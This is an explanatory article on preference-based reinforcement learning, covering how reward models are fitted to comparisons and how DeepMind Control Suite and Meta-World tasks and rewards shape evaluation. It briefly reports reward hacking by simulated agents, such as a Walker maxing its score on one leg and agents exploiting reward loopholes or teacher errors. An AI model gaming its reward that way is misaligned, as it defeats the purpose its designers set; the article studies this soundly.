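# Testing methods that learn from human feedback on the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World

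## How an agent learns from preferences, and why it is tested in simulation

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two short clips of its behaviour is better. The agent can be a robot, a simulated body or a program that plays a video game. Researchers developed the approach for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a formula to score it. Yet they mostly test it on tasks that already have such a formula. The two usual test beds are the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that stand, walk, run and balance, and Meta-World, a set of 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. In most of these tests, a program rather than a person compares the clips, using the benchmark's own formula. The researchers then grade the trained agent by that same formula or by a built-in check for success.

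This looks circular, and partly it is. The reasons for it lie in how the learning works.

### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and picks an action, such as how hard to drive each motor. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action, the environment gives the agent a numerical reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a stopping point, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

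A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function of pixels and joint angles would measure how well an egg is scrambled. A sparse reward, given only when the agent reaches the goal, is easy to write, but an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it and so have nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives partial credit at every step, which requires measuring progress. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points to projects that needed accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

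Partial credit can also lead to reward hacking, in which an agent collects the credit without doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that chased intermediate rewards without achieving the actual goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. When Lee and colleagues trained the Control Suite's two-legged Walker on the benchmark's hand-written reward, the agent reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

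Demonstrations are one alternative, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a gait for a body with many joints and no human shape, and an agent that copies a demonstrator struggles to surpass them. Comparing clips requires much less of the teacher, who only has to recognise the better one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. It is debated whether human judgement closes the loopholes, since, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, an agent may learn to exploit the teacher's errors instead.

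### The training loop

A person cannot simply take the place of the reward function. Agents often need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the person would have to rate all of it. The way round this is to train a second network, the reward model, on a modest number of judgements and let it rate everything else. In the 2017 experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. PEBBLE, an algorithm that later papers often build on, runs like this:

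1. The agent acts. A brand-new policy moves at random, and two clips of random twitching give a teacher little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 steps of exploration without any teacher, in which the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those already in its memory. From then on the agent follows its current policy, and the program stores every step.

2. The program picks pairs of segments, short clips from the stored behaviour. It can pick at random or look for informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models disagreed most. The gains are patchy. In some of their tasks this selection did worse than random choice, and Lee and colleagues found that selecting uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged Quadruped but added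 nothing on the simpler Walker and Cheetah.

3. A teacher compares the two segments, which typically last a second or two, and prefers one or calls a tie. Some set-ups also let the teacher decline to answer. Each such request is a query, and the number allowed is the feedback budget.

4. The program fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

5. The program trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which saves effort by learning from stored experience as well as new experience. The snag is that the stored steps carry rewards from older versions of the reward model. PEBBLE recalculates all of them whenever the model changes, and on Quadruped this relabelling alone improved performance markedly.

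Then the loop starts again, with a better policy that produces new kinds of behaviour to compare. When Christiano and colleagues instead asked all their queries at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

In the offline version, researchers start with a fixed set of recorded behaviour and collect labels on some of it. They fit a reward model to those labels, use it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and train the policy on the result without new interaction. The teacher therefore never gets to give feedback on the policy's own mistakes.

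### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The teacher supplies choices, while the policy needs numbers. Nearly all of this work bridges the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's output at one step, and $\hat R(A)$ for the sum of those outputs over segment A. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

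Only the difference between the two sums counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one query is

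$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

where $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$ if the teacher chose A, the reverse if the teacher chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose each segment has three steps. The reward model gives the steps of A the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which sum to 2.0, and those of B the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the teacher chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the teacher chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the next update raises B's values and lowers A's. After training on hundreds of queries, the model can rate behaviour that no teacher has seen.

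When the gap is large, the plain formula gives a near-certain prediction, so a single mistake by the teacher can produce a large loss. With a gap of 10, a contrary answer gives a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and the loss from one contrary answer at about 3.

Comparisons also don't fully determine the reward. Adding 5 to the reward at every step in the example raises both sums by 15, so the gap stays at 1. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that such a constant changes no preference. The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length. When lengths differ, a reward model whose values are all positive gives the agent more reward just for prolonging the episode.

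The comparisons also leave the values of single steps undetermined, and this gap is less harmless. Segment A would get the same sum, and so the same prediction, if its steps had the values 2.0, 0 and 0. The teacher's answer fits both versions equally well, but the policy learns from individual steps, so each version would train it differently. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss in performance on ten Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons each. They learned a score for actions from the comparisons, then updated the policy using the scores of either whole segments or single steps. The average success rate was 78% with whole segments and 67% or 63% with single steps, depending on the network. The learning was offline, and the quality of behaviour in the recordings stayed fairly even within a segment, which the authors acknowledge favours whole segments.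 The size of the loss may therefore be different in the interactive loop, where new queries can correct a bad guess.

### Why researchers hide a reward they already know

Suppose a robot has been trained on a person's answers to 1,000 queries. The natural way to judge the method is to score the robot by the reward the person had in mind, but nobody can observe that reward. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) name this as the obstacle to building a standard benchmark with real people. A poor result might mean that the algorithm failed, that the person changed criteria halfway, or that the person wanted something other than what the experimenter assumed.

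The usual solution follows from a definition in the 2017 paper, which says preferences are "generated by" a reward function if the teacher prefers one segment to another whenever the first has the higher summed reward. If researchers know that function, they can use it to check whether the agent earns a high return. So they choose a task that already has a reward function, called the ground-truth reward, and hide it from the agent. A program called the simulated teacher uses this reward to answer the agent's queries. The simplest simulated teacher, the oracle teacher, always prefers the segment with the higher summed reward, while others are programmed to make mistakes. At the end, the researchers compare the agent's return with that of an agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

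The time people would need to answer queries is another reason to simulate feedback. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues repeated each training run ten times, with up to 1,400 queries per run on the locomotion tasks. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, ten runs of 1,400 queries would take about 12 to 19 hours of human judging for one method on one task, and a typical paper compares several methods on several tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the work of building an interface, the delay between query and answer, and the variability of human answers are also likely reasons why so many studies use simulated feedback.

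Many simulated tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal even when the reward is hidden from it. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, so that the agent had to learn about falling from the comparisons.

Such a test measures how much of a given reward a method can recover from a limited number of comparisons. This is useful to know, because a method that cannot recover a simple reward from perfect answers is unlikely to do better with a tired human. But the test does not measure whether the reward was any good. For example, the Walker that moves on one leg would still get a top score, because an oracle teacher that works from the same reward would not favor two legs.

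### From Atari to the two suites

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers of 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017 and tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with both human contractors and an oracle teacher. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels came close to those trained on the real reward, and agents trained with 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful partial credit. Atari was harder, and on Space Invaders and Breakout the agents improved a good deal but never matched those trained on the real reward. Lee and colleagues moved testing to the two suites in June 2021 with PEBBLE. They used three locomotion tasks from the Control Suite and six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, and with enough oracle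 feedback PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. In November 2021, Lee and colleagues set out a protocol for such tests in B-Pref, with two tasks from each suite (Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, Button Press and Sweep Into), a set of simulated teachers and a common way of reporting returns.

Work five years later follows the same pattern. Hosseini and colleagues used the PEBBLE loop and B-Pref's teachers, made some of the teachers systematically wrong, and tested on two tasks from each suite whether an agent could learn which teachers to trust. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, worked offline on 16 Control Suite tasks, with a program labelling 2,000 pairs of segments per task. On Walker-walk, their agent reached an average return of about 962, while five earlier offline methods reached 220 or less. They used human labels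 only on one Meta-World task and a separate set of robot-hand tasks.

In *PrefO2O* (October 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried to transfer preferences from old tasks to a new one, so that the new task needs no human feedback. They collected 100 human labels for each old task, but they used a scripted teacher with access to the ground-truth reward to check the labels that their method generated for the new task. Their new tasks included Walker Walk from the Control Suite and five tasks from Meta-World.

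B-Pref's choice of tasks has proved sticky as well. Of the four 2026 papers here, three use Walker Walk and three use Sweep Into.

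## Choosing locomotion tasks: what the DeepMind Control Suite measures

Choosing a task for a preference experiment also means choosing a reward function. The simulated teacher uses that function to answer queries and the experimenter uses it to grade the agent, so readers need to know what earns points to interpret the final score. The reward functions in the DeepMind Control Suite are short enough to work through by hand.

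### Bodies, observations and actions

DeepMind released the suite in 2018 and includes it in the dm_control software package. The suite is a fixed set of tasks with a standard structure, meant for benchmarking (Doron, Trochim and colleagues, 2020). It runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move under motor forces, gravity and contact with the ground.

The simplest bodies are a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two and Quadruped has four. The most complex are a humanoid and a dog. Most bodies come with several tasks, each named after the body and the goal, as in walker-stand, walker-walk and walker-run. Walker is planar, meaning it moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

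At each step the agent receives either a list of numbers or a camera image. For Walker the list has 24 numbers: 14 for the orientations of the body parts, one for the height of the torso and nine for velocities. In nearly every task, one list is enough to work out the full state of the body. An image is harder to use, partly because one frame does not show speed, so agents that learn from pixels usually get the last few frames together. The agent's action is also a list of numbers, one per motor, each between −1 and 1. Walker has 6 motors, Quadruped has 12 and the dog has 38.

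The tasks have no terminal states, so a walker that falls over can try to get up, and in principle the task goes on forever. For testing, each episode ends after 1,000 steps, which is 25 seconds of simulated time for Walker and 20 for Quadruped. This suits preference experiments because the agent can't learn from an early ending that it has fallen, and equal episode lengths make a constant error in the reward model harmless.

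### How the rewards are built

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 in every task in the suite except one family of textbook control problems. Some tasks have sparse rewards, which are either 0 or 1. The others compute a dense reward with a helper function called tolerance(), which turns a physical measurement, such as height or speed, into a score.

The programmer gives tolerance() a range of acceptable values. Inside the range the score is 1. Outside it the score falls, and three further settings determine how: a distance called the margin, the score at exactly that distance from the range, and the shape of the curve. Take a range with a lower bound $b$ and no upper bound, a margin $m$ and a score $v$ at the margin. If the measurement $x$ is below $b$, write $d = (b - x)/m$ for the shortfall counted in margins. The two shapes that matter here are then

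$$\text{Gaussian: } v^{\,d^2} \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \max\big(0,\; 1 - (1 - v)\,d\big)$$

A task usually needs more than one such score, and its programmer combines them by averaging or multiplying, both of which keep the result between 0 and 1. If the scores are multiplied, a zero on any of them makes the whole reward zero, whereas an agent can make up for that zero with a high score elsewhere if they are averaged.

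Each step in these tasks gives a reward between 0 and 1, and an episode has 1,000 steps, so returns must fall between 0 and 1,000. This lets researchers plot results for a pendulum and a dog on the same axis, and average returns over tasks without rescaling.

### Walker-walk in numbers

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out the reward for walker-walk as a formula. It has three ingredients.

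The height score $H$ is 1 when the torso is at least 1.2 metres above the ground. Below that height, the score falls along the Gaussian curve, reaching 0.1 at a margin of 0.6 metres below it. A torso at 0.9 metres is short by half the margin, so it scores $0.1^{0.25}$, or about 0.56.

The upright score is $U = (1 + \cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the torso's tilt from the vertical. It is 1 for an upright torso, 0.5 for a horizontal one and 0 for an upside-down one.

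The speed score $M$ is 1 at forward speeds of 1 m/s or more. Below that, it falls linearly, with a margin of 0.5 m/s and a score of 0.5 at the margin. Between 0 and 1 m/s, the score therefore equals the speed in m/s, so 0.3 m/s scores 0.3. Standing still or moving backwards scores 0.

The reward for one step is

$$r = \frac{3H + U}{4} \times \frac{5M + 1}{6}$$

For a walker that stands still at full height with its torso upright, $H$ and $U$ are both 1 and $M$ is 0, so the reward is 1/6 per step, or about 167 points over the episode. At half the target speed, $M$ is 0.5 and the reward is 3.5/6 per step, or about 583 points. At the target speed, the walker scores the full 1,000.

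An agent can also earn 1,000 at two or three times the target speed because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the speed score levels off at the target and doesn't fall at higher speeds. The reward formula has no term for how the legs move, how smoothly the body travels or how much effort the motors use. A walker can therefore get a perfect score by limping, skipping or sprinting, and trained agents do find such solutions, as the one-legged gait in the PEBBLE experiments showed.

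The formula does constrain the gait in one indirect way. Speeds above the target earn no extra points, so a fast step cannot make up for a slow one. A walker that spends half its time at 0.5 m/s and half at 1.5 m/s covers the same ground as a steady one at 1 m/s, but it earns only about 792 points. The agent can raise its score by the same amount either by walking more evenly or by speeding up until even its slowest moments are above 1 m/s.

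Posture affects the reward less than one might expect. Leaning the torso 30 degrees while keeping it at full height reduces the reward by less than 2%. A walker that crouches with its torso at 0.9 metres and moves at full speed earns about 672 points, more than an upright one at half speed. Even a walker lying flat, with its torso 0.2 metres off the ground, would earn about 126 points if it could slide along at 1 m/s, because a horizontal torso still has an upright score of 0.5. Cao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect of multiplying posture by speed when they argue that it stops an agent from trading one for the other and that a fallen walker earns nothing however fast it slides.

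These details also affect the simulated teacher. Suppose it compares two segments in which the walker is upright and at full height, moving at 1.2 m/s in one and 3 m/s in the other. Every step of both earns a reward of 1, so an oracle teacher has no reason to prefer either. If the torso dips by a centimetre in one segment, the oracle prefers the other, even though most people would notice the difference in speed at once and hardly notice the dip. Late in training, when most of the agent's behaviour scores close to 1, differences this small may decide many queries.

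### The same score on other reward functions

Quadruped-walk has a simpler formula, with a target speed of 0.5 m/s. Cao and colleagues give it as the same upright score as before, $(1 + \cos\theta)/2$, multiplied by a speed score. The speed score again falls to 0.5 at a margin of 0.5 m/s below the target, but here a robot at that margin is standing still. A quadruped that stands upright without moving for the whole episode therefore scores 500 points.

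The same return can reflect different behavior on walker-walk and quadruped-walk. A return of 500 requires a steady upright walk at 0.4 m/s on walker-walk, but on quadruped-walk the robot only has to stay upright. For a return of 800, an upright walker needs to reach 76% of its target speed, while an upright quadruped needs 60%.

*Residual Reward Models* starts from a rough reward that the researchers already have and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. In one version for the Control Suite, the rough reward is a penalty for tilting the torso. Cao and colleagues note that this penalty alone keeps the robot standing, and that the agent must learn to move forward from the preferences. Under the suite's reward formula, standing earns up to 500 points on quadruped-walk but at most 167 on walker-walk. The main experiment compares the method with PEBBLE, which starts without a rough reward,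 so part of any lead on quadruped-walk could come from the penalty rather than from better use of feedback. Judging the comparison fairly requires the score of an agent trained on the penalty alone.

Tasks with the same name can also have different rewards. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses the suite's Walker body but defines its own reward for walker-walk. Like the suite's reward, it multiplies a posture score by a speed score that levels off at 1 m/s. However, it leaves out the sixth of the reward that the suite gives for posture alone, so a walker that stands still earns nothing. Unlike the suite's reward, it also subtracts points when the torso rises above 1.2 metres.

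Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, the code for the Walker body with the reward removed, and asked it for a reward that would make the robot "walk normally". They sampled five answers and kept the one that ran best. It uses the same three terms as the suite's own reward, height, uprightness and speed, but adds them instead of multiplying them. Its speed term peaks at 1 m/s and falls off on both sides. Under this reward, a walker gets half of the maximum for standing still and no more than half for moving at 2 m/s.

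Here is what an upright robot at full height would earn over 1,000 steps under each of these formulas, with the GPT-5 version rescaled to a maximum of 1,000:

| Reward function | Backwards at target speed | Standing still | Half the target speed | Target speed | Twice the target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, the suite's own | 167 | 167 | 583 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quadruped-walk, the suite's own | 0 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
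| Walker-walk in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker-walk by GPT-5, in Cao and colleagues | 500 | 500 | 568 | 1,000 | 500 |

Cao and colleagues treat the two-sided speed term as a flaw because the suite does not penalize fast walking. GPT-5's term arguably fits the ordinary meaning of "walk" better than the suite's reward does. Adding the terms together is harder to defend, because early in training, when the walker barely moves, GPT-5's speed term is almost flat and the agent can improve its score only by standing better.

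The suite's reward formulas are also easy for a reward model to learn because the model's input can contain the quantities they use. The reward model typically receives the same list of numbers as the policy. For Quadruped, that list has 78 entries, including the torso's uprightness and forward velocity, so the model only has to find those two entries and a simple rule that combines them. A person's idea of good walking may depend on the rhythm of the legs or the look of the whole movement, which no single entry contains. An amount of feedback that is ample for learning the suite's reward may therefore be too small for learning what a person prefers.

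### Which tasks preference papers use

The suite offers dozens of tasks, but preference-learning papers usually use only a handful. Four years after B-Pref, Cao and colleagues still use the same two tasks it did, walker-walk and quadruped-walk. Yang and colleagues are an exception, with 16 tasks.

Research on ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the reward directly, helps show what the usual choice of tasks leaves out. In *V-Simba*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents from camera images on 18 Control Suite tasks, 11 of medium difficulty and 7 hard. They dropped a third group because its tasks were too easy. Walker-walk is in neither the medium nor the hard group. The table compares some of their tasks with those used in the preference papers.

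| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in an action | Group in Kim and colleagues | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 24 | 6 | not included | PEBBLE, B-Pref, Cao and colleagues |
| cheetah-run | 17 | 6 | medium | PEBBLE |
| quadruped-walk | 78 | 12 | medium | PEBBLE, B-Pref, Cao and colleagues |
| walker-run | 24 | 6 | medium | none of the three |
| hopper-hop | 15 | 4 | medium | none of the three |
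| quadruped-run | 78 | 12 | medium | none of the three |
| humanoid-walk | 67 | 24 | hard | none of the three |
| dog-walk | 223 | 38 | hard | none of the three |

Some of the omissions have plausible technical reasons. On a sparse-reward task such as cartpole-swingup-sparse, almost every early segment has a total reward of 0. An oracle teacher comparing two such segments can only call a tie, and the reward model learns next to nothing from ties. On the humanoid and dog tasks, even an agent trained on the true reward may not learn in the time available. If it doesn't, a preference-trained agent will fail too, and that failure won't show whether the feedback method is any good. Neither reason applies to walker-run or quadruped-run, which use bodies that preference researchers already work with.

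An advantage of the small selection is that a new method tested on walker-walk and quadruped-walk can be compared with PEBBLE and its many successors, provided the reward, the budget and the timing of the queries match. Cao and colleagues kept to PEBBLE's schedule for this purpose. They asked 50 queries every 20,000 steps on walker-walk, up to a total of 500, and 50 every 30,000 steps on quadruped-walk, up to 1,000. They ran each method with ten random seeds and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs.

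### How much room is left

On walker-walk, the best methods have little left to gain. Yang and colleagues reached 962 of 1,000 points offline, about what a walker would score if it stood still for the first 46 steps, a little over a second, and then walked perfectly. Some of the missing 38 points may be lost while the walker gets up to speed, in which case no feedback method could recover them.

But a task on which one method scores near the maximum can still separate that method from others. The five earlier offline methods in the same comparison scored 220 or less, hardly more than the 167 a walker gets for standing still. This suggests that walker-walk is still a useful test offline, where the agent cannot collect new experience to correct its mistakes. It will be less useful for comparing new methods with the one that already scores 962.

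Walker-walk is less informative in the interactive loop. Given enough feedback, PEBBLE already matched training on the true reward in 2021, and the method of choosing queries made no difference on Walker, although it mattered on Quadruped. An evaluator can still make walker-walk harder by cutting the feedback budget or adding errors to the teacher's answers. The test then measures how quickly or robustly a method learns to walk well, since most methods will get there eventually.

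Quadruped-walk leaves more room for scores to differ, and Cao and colleagues found that their own variants also performed differently on it. Starting with a reward learned from demonstrations led to higher returns but also a wider spread between runs, which they attributed to the body's sensitivity to its starting position. Agents learned more slowly with the language model's reward than with the simple penalty for tilting. However, standing still earns 500 points, half of the scale, so differences between methods that can all keep the robot upright are confined to the upper half.

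Agents that learn from images still have plenty of room to improve on the harder tasks. After a million steps, Kim and colleagues' agent averaged 467 points out of 1,000 over their 18 tasks. On the seven dog and humanoid tasks, it performed about as well as a leading rival, and they write that full success "remains elusive". They also mention a gap between agents that learn from images and agents that receive the state as numbers. Most preference experiments use the numbers, so their agents probably have less room to improve on these tasks than the average of 467 suggests.

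A benchmark can leave room for higher scores and still fail to separate methods. Kim and colleagues removed or changed one component of their network at a time and measured the effect on the same 18 tasks. The seven altered versions averaged between 401 and 453 points, compared with 467 for the full version. Each average rests on three random seeds, and the reported margins of error run from 73 to 99 points, larger than any of the seven drops. A preference-learning paper that moved to harder tasks with as few runs could easily report lower scores without ranking the methods any more clearly.

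Walker-run is a middle option that keeps the same body but raises the target speed from walker-walk's 1 m/s to 8 m/s. The reward formula is otherwise the same. A steady upright walk at 1 m/s, which earns 1,000 points on walker-walk, earns about 271 on walker-run. The observations and actions also stay the same, so an experimenter who has walker-walk working can switch with very little extra work. The higher target also lets the oracle teacher prefer a segment at 3 m/s to one at 1.2 m/s, whereas both would earn full reward on walker-walk.

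## Choosing manipulation tasks: what Meta-World measures, and in which version

Unlike walking, Meta-World's tasks have a definite end. A drawer, for example, is either open or shut after an attempt, so an evaluator can report the share of attempts that succeed. Each task also has a dense reward for training. Meta-World's developers have rewritten these rewards since the first release, and researchers kept comparing results from the old rewards with results from the new ones.

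### The arm and what it observes

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes 50 tasks for one simulated robot, a Sawyer arm with a two-fingered gripper that works at a table. Some tasks need only a push, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Others need a grasp, such as picking up a peg and inserting it sideways into a hole. In a few, the arm has to use one object to move another, such as pushing a box with a stick. Like the Control Suite, Meta-World runs on MuJoCo.

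The agent's action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper through space and the fourth opens and closes its fingers. The agent has to learn where to put the gripper and when to close it, whereas in Walker or Quadruped it controls each joint and has to coordinate them into a gait.

The observation has 39 numbers in every task:

| Part of the observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position of the gripper | 3 |
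| How far the gripper is open | 1 |
| Position and orientation of the first object | 7 |
| Position and orientation of the second object | 7 |
| The same 18 numbers from the previous step | 18 |
| Position of the goal | 3 |

If a task has only one object, the entries for the second object are zero. The positions are exact, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot often has no direct access to them. They suggest learning from images as future work.

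With exact positions, a preference-trained agent's policy doesn't have to find the door handle in an image, and its reward model can easily measure progress. Progress on most tasks depends mainly on the distances from gripper to object and from object to goal, which can be calculated from nine of the 39 numbers.

### A suite for many tasks, used for one at a time

Yu and colleagues built Meta-World to test whether an agent can learn many tasks at once. In the multi-task tests, MT10 and MT50, one policy trains on 10 or 50 tasks and is tested on the same tasks. In the meta-learning tests, ML10 and ML45, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and must adapt to five new ones after a little practice.

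Both kinds of test were hard. In the 2021 revision of the paper, the best multi-task method succeeded in 68% of attempts on MT10 and 39% on MT50, and the best meta-learners succeeded in 36% on the new tasks of ML10 and 40% on those of ML45. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 50% on the new tasks. However, its agent could observe the goal's position, which *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes as hidden in the suite's meta-learning tests, so part of the gain may come from seeing the goal.

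Preference papers mostly avoid this difficulty by training a separate agent for each task. Yu and colleagues also did this, with three runs per task, to check that every task was learnable, and found that SAC could learn all 50 "to some degree". They did not intend it as an official way to use the benchmark. It is still a sensible choice for a preference experiment, since an agent that fails on MT50 may have failed at learning many tasks at once rather than at learning from feedback. But a good result "on Meta-World" from separately trained agents does not measure the ability the suite was built to test.

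It also usually covers only a small part of the 50 tasks. B-Pref used two and PEBBLE six. *Preference VLM* (2025), which combines human feedback with judgements from a vision-language model, used five: opening a door, opening and closing a drawer, and opening and closing a window. In all five, the object is attached to a hinge or rail, so the arm cannot drop it or knock it off the table.

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) gives a reason why tasks with several stages are harder to teach. A teacher can't give feedback on where the arm should carry a block until the arm has learned to pick the block up. If the query budget is used up before then, no queries are left for the carrying stage. The paper also says that earlier work needed up to 50,000 simulated answers on some Meta-World tasks. At the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in the 2017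 experiments, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give that many answers for a single run.

The choice of tasks can also decide which method looks best. Taranovic and colleagues ran several other offline methods on the ten tasks of their PAWS experiments, again with 500 comparisons each. One was *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), or CPL, which adjusts the policy directly to fit the comparisons instead of first training a reward model. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the tasks. Its last column covers the seven preference methods in the paper's main comparison, two of them versions of PAWS.

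| Task | CPL | PAWS (simple network) | Lowest to highest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 87 | 82 | 69–87 |
| Drawer Open | 79 | 75 | 55–79 |
| Door Open | 71 | 98 | 59–98 |
| Peg Insert Side | 68 | 82 | 49–82 |
| Sweep Into | 66 | 74 | 57–74 |
| Push Back | 45 | 53 | 38–56 |
| Window Close | 85 | 99 | 83–99 |

CPL would have ranked first in a paper that tested only Button Press and Drawer Open, though by less than the margins of error, while PAWS would have been far ahead of CPL in one that tested Door Open and Peg Insert Side. The gap between the best and worst of the seven methods was widest on Door Open, at 39 points. It was only 16 points on Window Close, where five methods scored 94% or more, leaving little room for a better method to score higher. Push Back leaves plenty of room, but its gap was hardly any wider than Window Close's.

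McLean and colleagues chose tasks more evenly when they built a new set of 25, taking 12 that an agent had solved when trained on all 50 and 13 that it had not. Researchers testing preference-based methods could choose tasks the same way, using results from agents trained on one task at a time with the ground-truth reward, although the unsolved tasks would be as uninformative as the humanoid. Tasks that such an agent solves slowly or only in some runs are probably the most useful.

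### When a task counts as done

For most tasks, an attempt succeeds if the object comes within a set distance of its goal. Yu and colleagues chose this distance separately for each task:

| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Button Press | Button within 2 cm of its target position |
| Drawer Open | Drawer within 3 cm of its target position |
| Window Open, Window Close | Window within 5 cm of its target position |
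| Drawer Close | Drawer within 5.5 cm of its target position |
| Peg Insert Side | Peg within 7 cm of its target position |
| Door Open | Door within 8 cm of its target position |
| Lever Pull | Lever within 7.5 degrees of its target angle |
| Disassemble | Nut more than 15 cm above its starting height |
| Stick Push | Object within 12 cm of its target, with the stick in the gripper |

In Sweep Into, the arm must sweep a puck into a hole in the table. The dense reward jumps to its maximum once the puck is within 5 cm of the target.

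Apart from a few conditions such as the grasp in Stick Push, the tests measure only where the object ends up. An arm passes Drawer Close whether it slams the drawer or eases it shut. Walker-walk has the same limitation. The allowed distances also differ enough between tasks that an 80% success rate on Button Press reflects a different degree of precision from 80% on Door Open, so an average over tasks mixes strict tests with lenient ones.

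### The V1 rewards

McLean and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original suite, explain how both sets of dense rewards came about.

The developers wrote the original set, V1, by adapting one reward function for picking up an object and placing it at a goal. That function led the arm through a fixed routine:

1. Move the open gripper above the object.
2. Lower it.
3. Close it on the object, and remember that this has happened.
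4. Lift the object high enough to clear any wall.
5. Carry it to a point above the goal.
6. Lower it.

For each new task the developers removed the steps it didn't need, so a reaching task kept only the part about moving towards a goal. McLean and colleagues report that on some tasks an agent could maximise the resulting V1 reward without ever reaching a high success rate. The scale was also awkward, since the reward for one step of the pick-and-place task ranged from slightly below zero to about 1,200.

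The remembered step is a particular problem for preference learning because the usual reward model predicts a reward from only the current observation and action. If the true reward depends on whether the gripper closed on the object earlier, the same observation and action can have different rewards, and the model cannot reproduce both.

### The V2 rewards

For the second set, V2, the developers wrote mostly separate reward functions for the 50 tasks. They wanted proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to reach a high success rate on every task within 20 million steps. They also wanted the rewards to be similar in size across tasks, to be independent of earlier steps, and to dictate the arm's movements as little as possible. PPO reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

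A V2 reward starts from conditions such as "the gripper is at the object" and scores how nearly each one holds. The scoring function works like tolerance() in the Control Suite but uses a different curve. For a measurement that lies $d$ margins outside the accepted range, the score is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 9d^2}$$

which is about 0.31 at half a margin and 0.1 at a full one. The margin is usually the distance at the start of the episode, so the score begins a little above 0.1 and climbs to 1 as the gripper or the object gets where it should be. To require two conditions at once, the developers used the Hamacher product,

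$$T(a, b) = \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

Like ordinary multiplication, it gives zero if either score is zero, but it gives a higher result for middling scores. For example, two scores of 0.5 give 0.33 instead of 0.25. The developers then scaled the results to a maximum of 10 per step, which worked better in training than a maximum of 1.

In Yu and colleagues' formula for Button Press, for example, the agent earns up to 2 points for bringing the gripper to the button. Once the gripper is within 5 cm, the agent can earn up to 8 more for pushing the button in. An arm that hovers at the button without pressing it can collect almost 3 of the 10 points at every step.

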